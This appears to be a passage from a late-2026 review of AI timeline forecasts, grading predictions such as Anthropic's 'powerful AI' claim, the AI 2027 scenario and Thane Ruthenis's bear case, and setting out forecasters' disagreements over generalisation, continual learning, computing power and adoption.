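Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early. Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Anthropic's forecast will soon be tested. It predicted that "powerful AI", which its chief executive Dario Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance. According to METR, AI still needs people for the most important parts of model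 training, which suggests that Anthropic's forecast was too early, though perhaps not by many years.

These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a slowdown. They are weaker evidence about remote work, because most of the questions concern scores that a program can calculate. The forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, including Todd, were right. Forecasts have been too slow for 18 months, but the next one may not be. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted that progress had been slower than some good arguments had suggested it might be, but by late 2026 he had underestimated it. Mowshowitz reports that he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

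*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was among the most aggressive forecasts of 2025. In its scenario, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but most of them had later medians, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". If it came true a year late, it would still roughly match their expectations.

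The AI 2027 scenario has come closer than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. One critic objected at Second Thoughts that the average hid the most important failure. The estimated speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centers raised the average. This was a good objection at the time, but by November Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's estimate that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change is real progress and some comes from a different way of measuring, and it is hard to tell how much.

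Thane Ruthenis took the opposite view in *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025. He expected language models to become useful tools but not general intelligence, and thought the world probably had until at least 2030. His more specific predictions can be checked now:

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 bring only subtle improvements and meaningless gains on benchmarks | Wrong |
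| FrontierMath falls by the end of 2025 | Too early, since the best score was then 40% |
| Agents keep breaking down on complex software | Mostly wrong, since METR's horizon has grown from about an hour to a working week |
| Reports of innovations by AI prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics, though partly right about some laboratory results |
| Training on checkable problems doesn't help much elsewhere | Too pessimistic, but progress elsewhere is slower |
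| AI replaces few workers | Right so far |

Ruthenis allowed for one exception to his forecast. He wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might fail. Many mathematical problems are still open, but an AI that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis is close enough to his exception that his forecast is no longer much of a guide.

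Harth's forecast in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* was more than ten years, perhaps 15, so it's too early to judge. But the reasoning behind it has held up poorly. He estimated that the reasoning models of early 2025 could manage about four consecutive reasoning steps, a number he admitted making up, and thought serious research needed vastly more. He allowed that models might jump from four steps to 1,000 in two years if sequential reasoning turned out to be a single trick. Within a year, GPT-5 had produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a planning puzzle. Such plans are easy to check, though, and Harth was more worried about reasoning that invents new concepts. He also thought that people working with AI might outperform either alone for a long time, and Alpöge's work with Claude is a good example.

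### What the forecasters disagree about

The largest disagreement is over whether skill at checkable tasks leads to good judgment elsewhere. In its model, the AI Futures Project treats a system that can automate all white-collar work as a further milestone on the same path as a superhuman AI researcher. Tadepalli replies that getting from such a researcher to full white-collar automation may require data from many other fields, which better AI research can't supply by itself. Tadepalli adds that METR's report is not evidence about this. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between results on checkable and open-ended tasks.

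Agents may be behind on messy work by a fixed delay, or they may also be improving at it more slowly than on METR's tasks. If their time horizon on messy work is 33 times shorter but doubles every 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks, it reaches 2,000 hours in late 2029. If it doubles every 7.2 months, it reaches 2,000 hours in early 2033. Whether the gap is growing matters more than its current size, so testing successive models on the same messy tasks would be more useful than measuring the latest model again.

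Forecasters also disagree about whether AI needs another major breakthrough, especially one that lets it keep learning on the job. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, described a slow scenario and a fast one. Even the fast scenario required about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, probably including one in continual learning. In that scenario, AI that could replace people in 95% of economic activity would arrive before the end of 2028 only with unusually good luck. Agents have since become able to work for many hours, as in the fast scenario. There has been no comparable breakthrough in continual learning, though better notes and longer contexts have made it less urgent.

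METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index hardly test whether an agent remembers last month's work, so agents could reach the targets on both while still forgetting it. A forecaster who thinks continual learning is essential should therefore put little weight on either projection above. Forecasters have no reason to add years for the invention of continual learning if they think notes are good enough.

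Computing power is a third source of disagreement. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. After the METR report, he considers early automation much more likely. If more labor alone has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, computing power can't be as strict a limit as some economists believed. But it could still become one later. If a company had only enough chips to test ten ideas a week, a thousand automated researchers with good ideas would have to wait to test them. Some improvements may also appear only in very large training runs, and thinking faster wouldn't reduce the computing power those runs need.

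Forecasters disagree about adoption partly because they are forecasting different events. Suppose AI could do an office job two years from now, and firms then took six years to reorganize around it. If AI progressed twice as fast, the whole change would take seven years instead of eight. For that job, Kapoor and colleagues would be right that organizations limit the speed of adoption, even if the AI Futures Project were right about the technology. AI companies can adopt their own systems much faster, so automated research could come years before automated office work, even if the same model could do both. Kapoor and colleagues would be wrong if AI systems could also do most of the reorganizing, for example by moving a firm's records, rewriting its procedures and training its staff.
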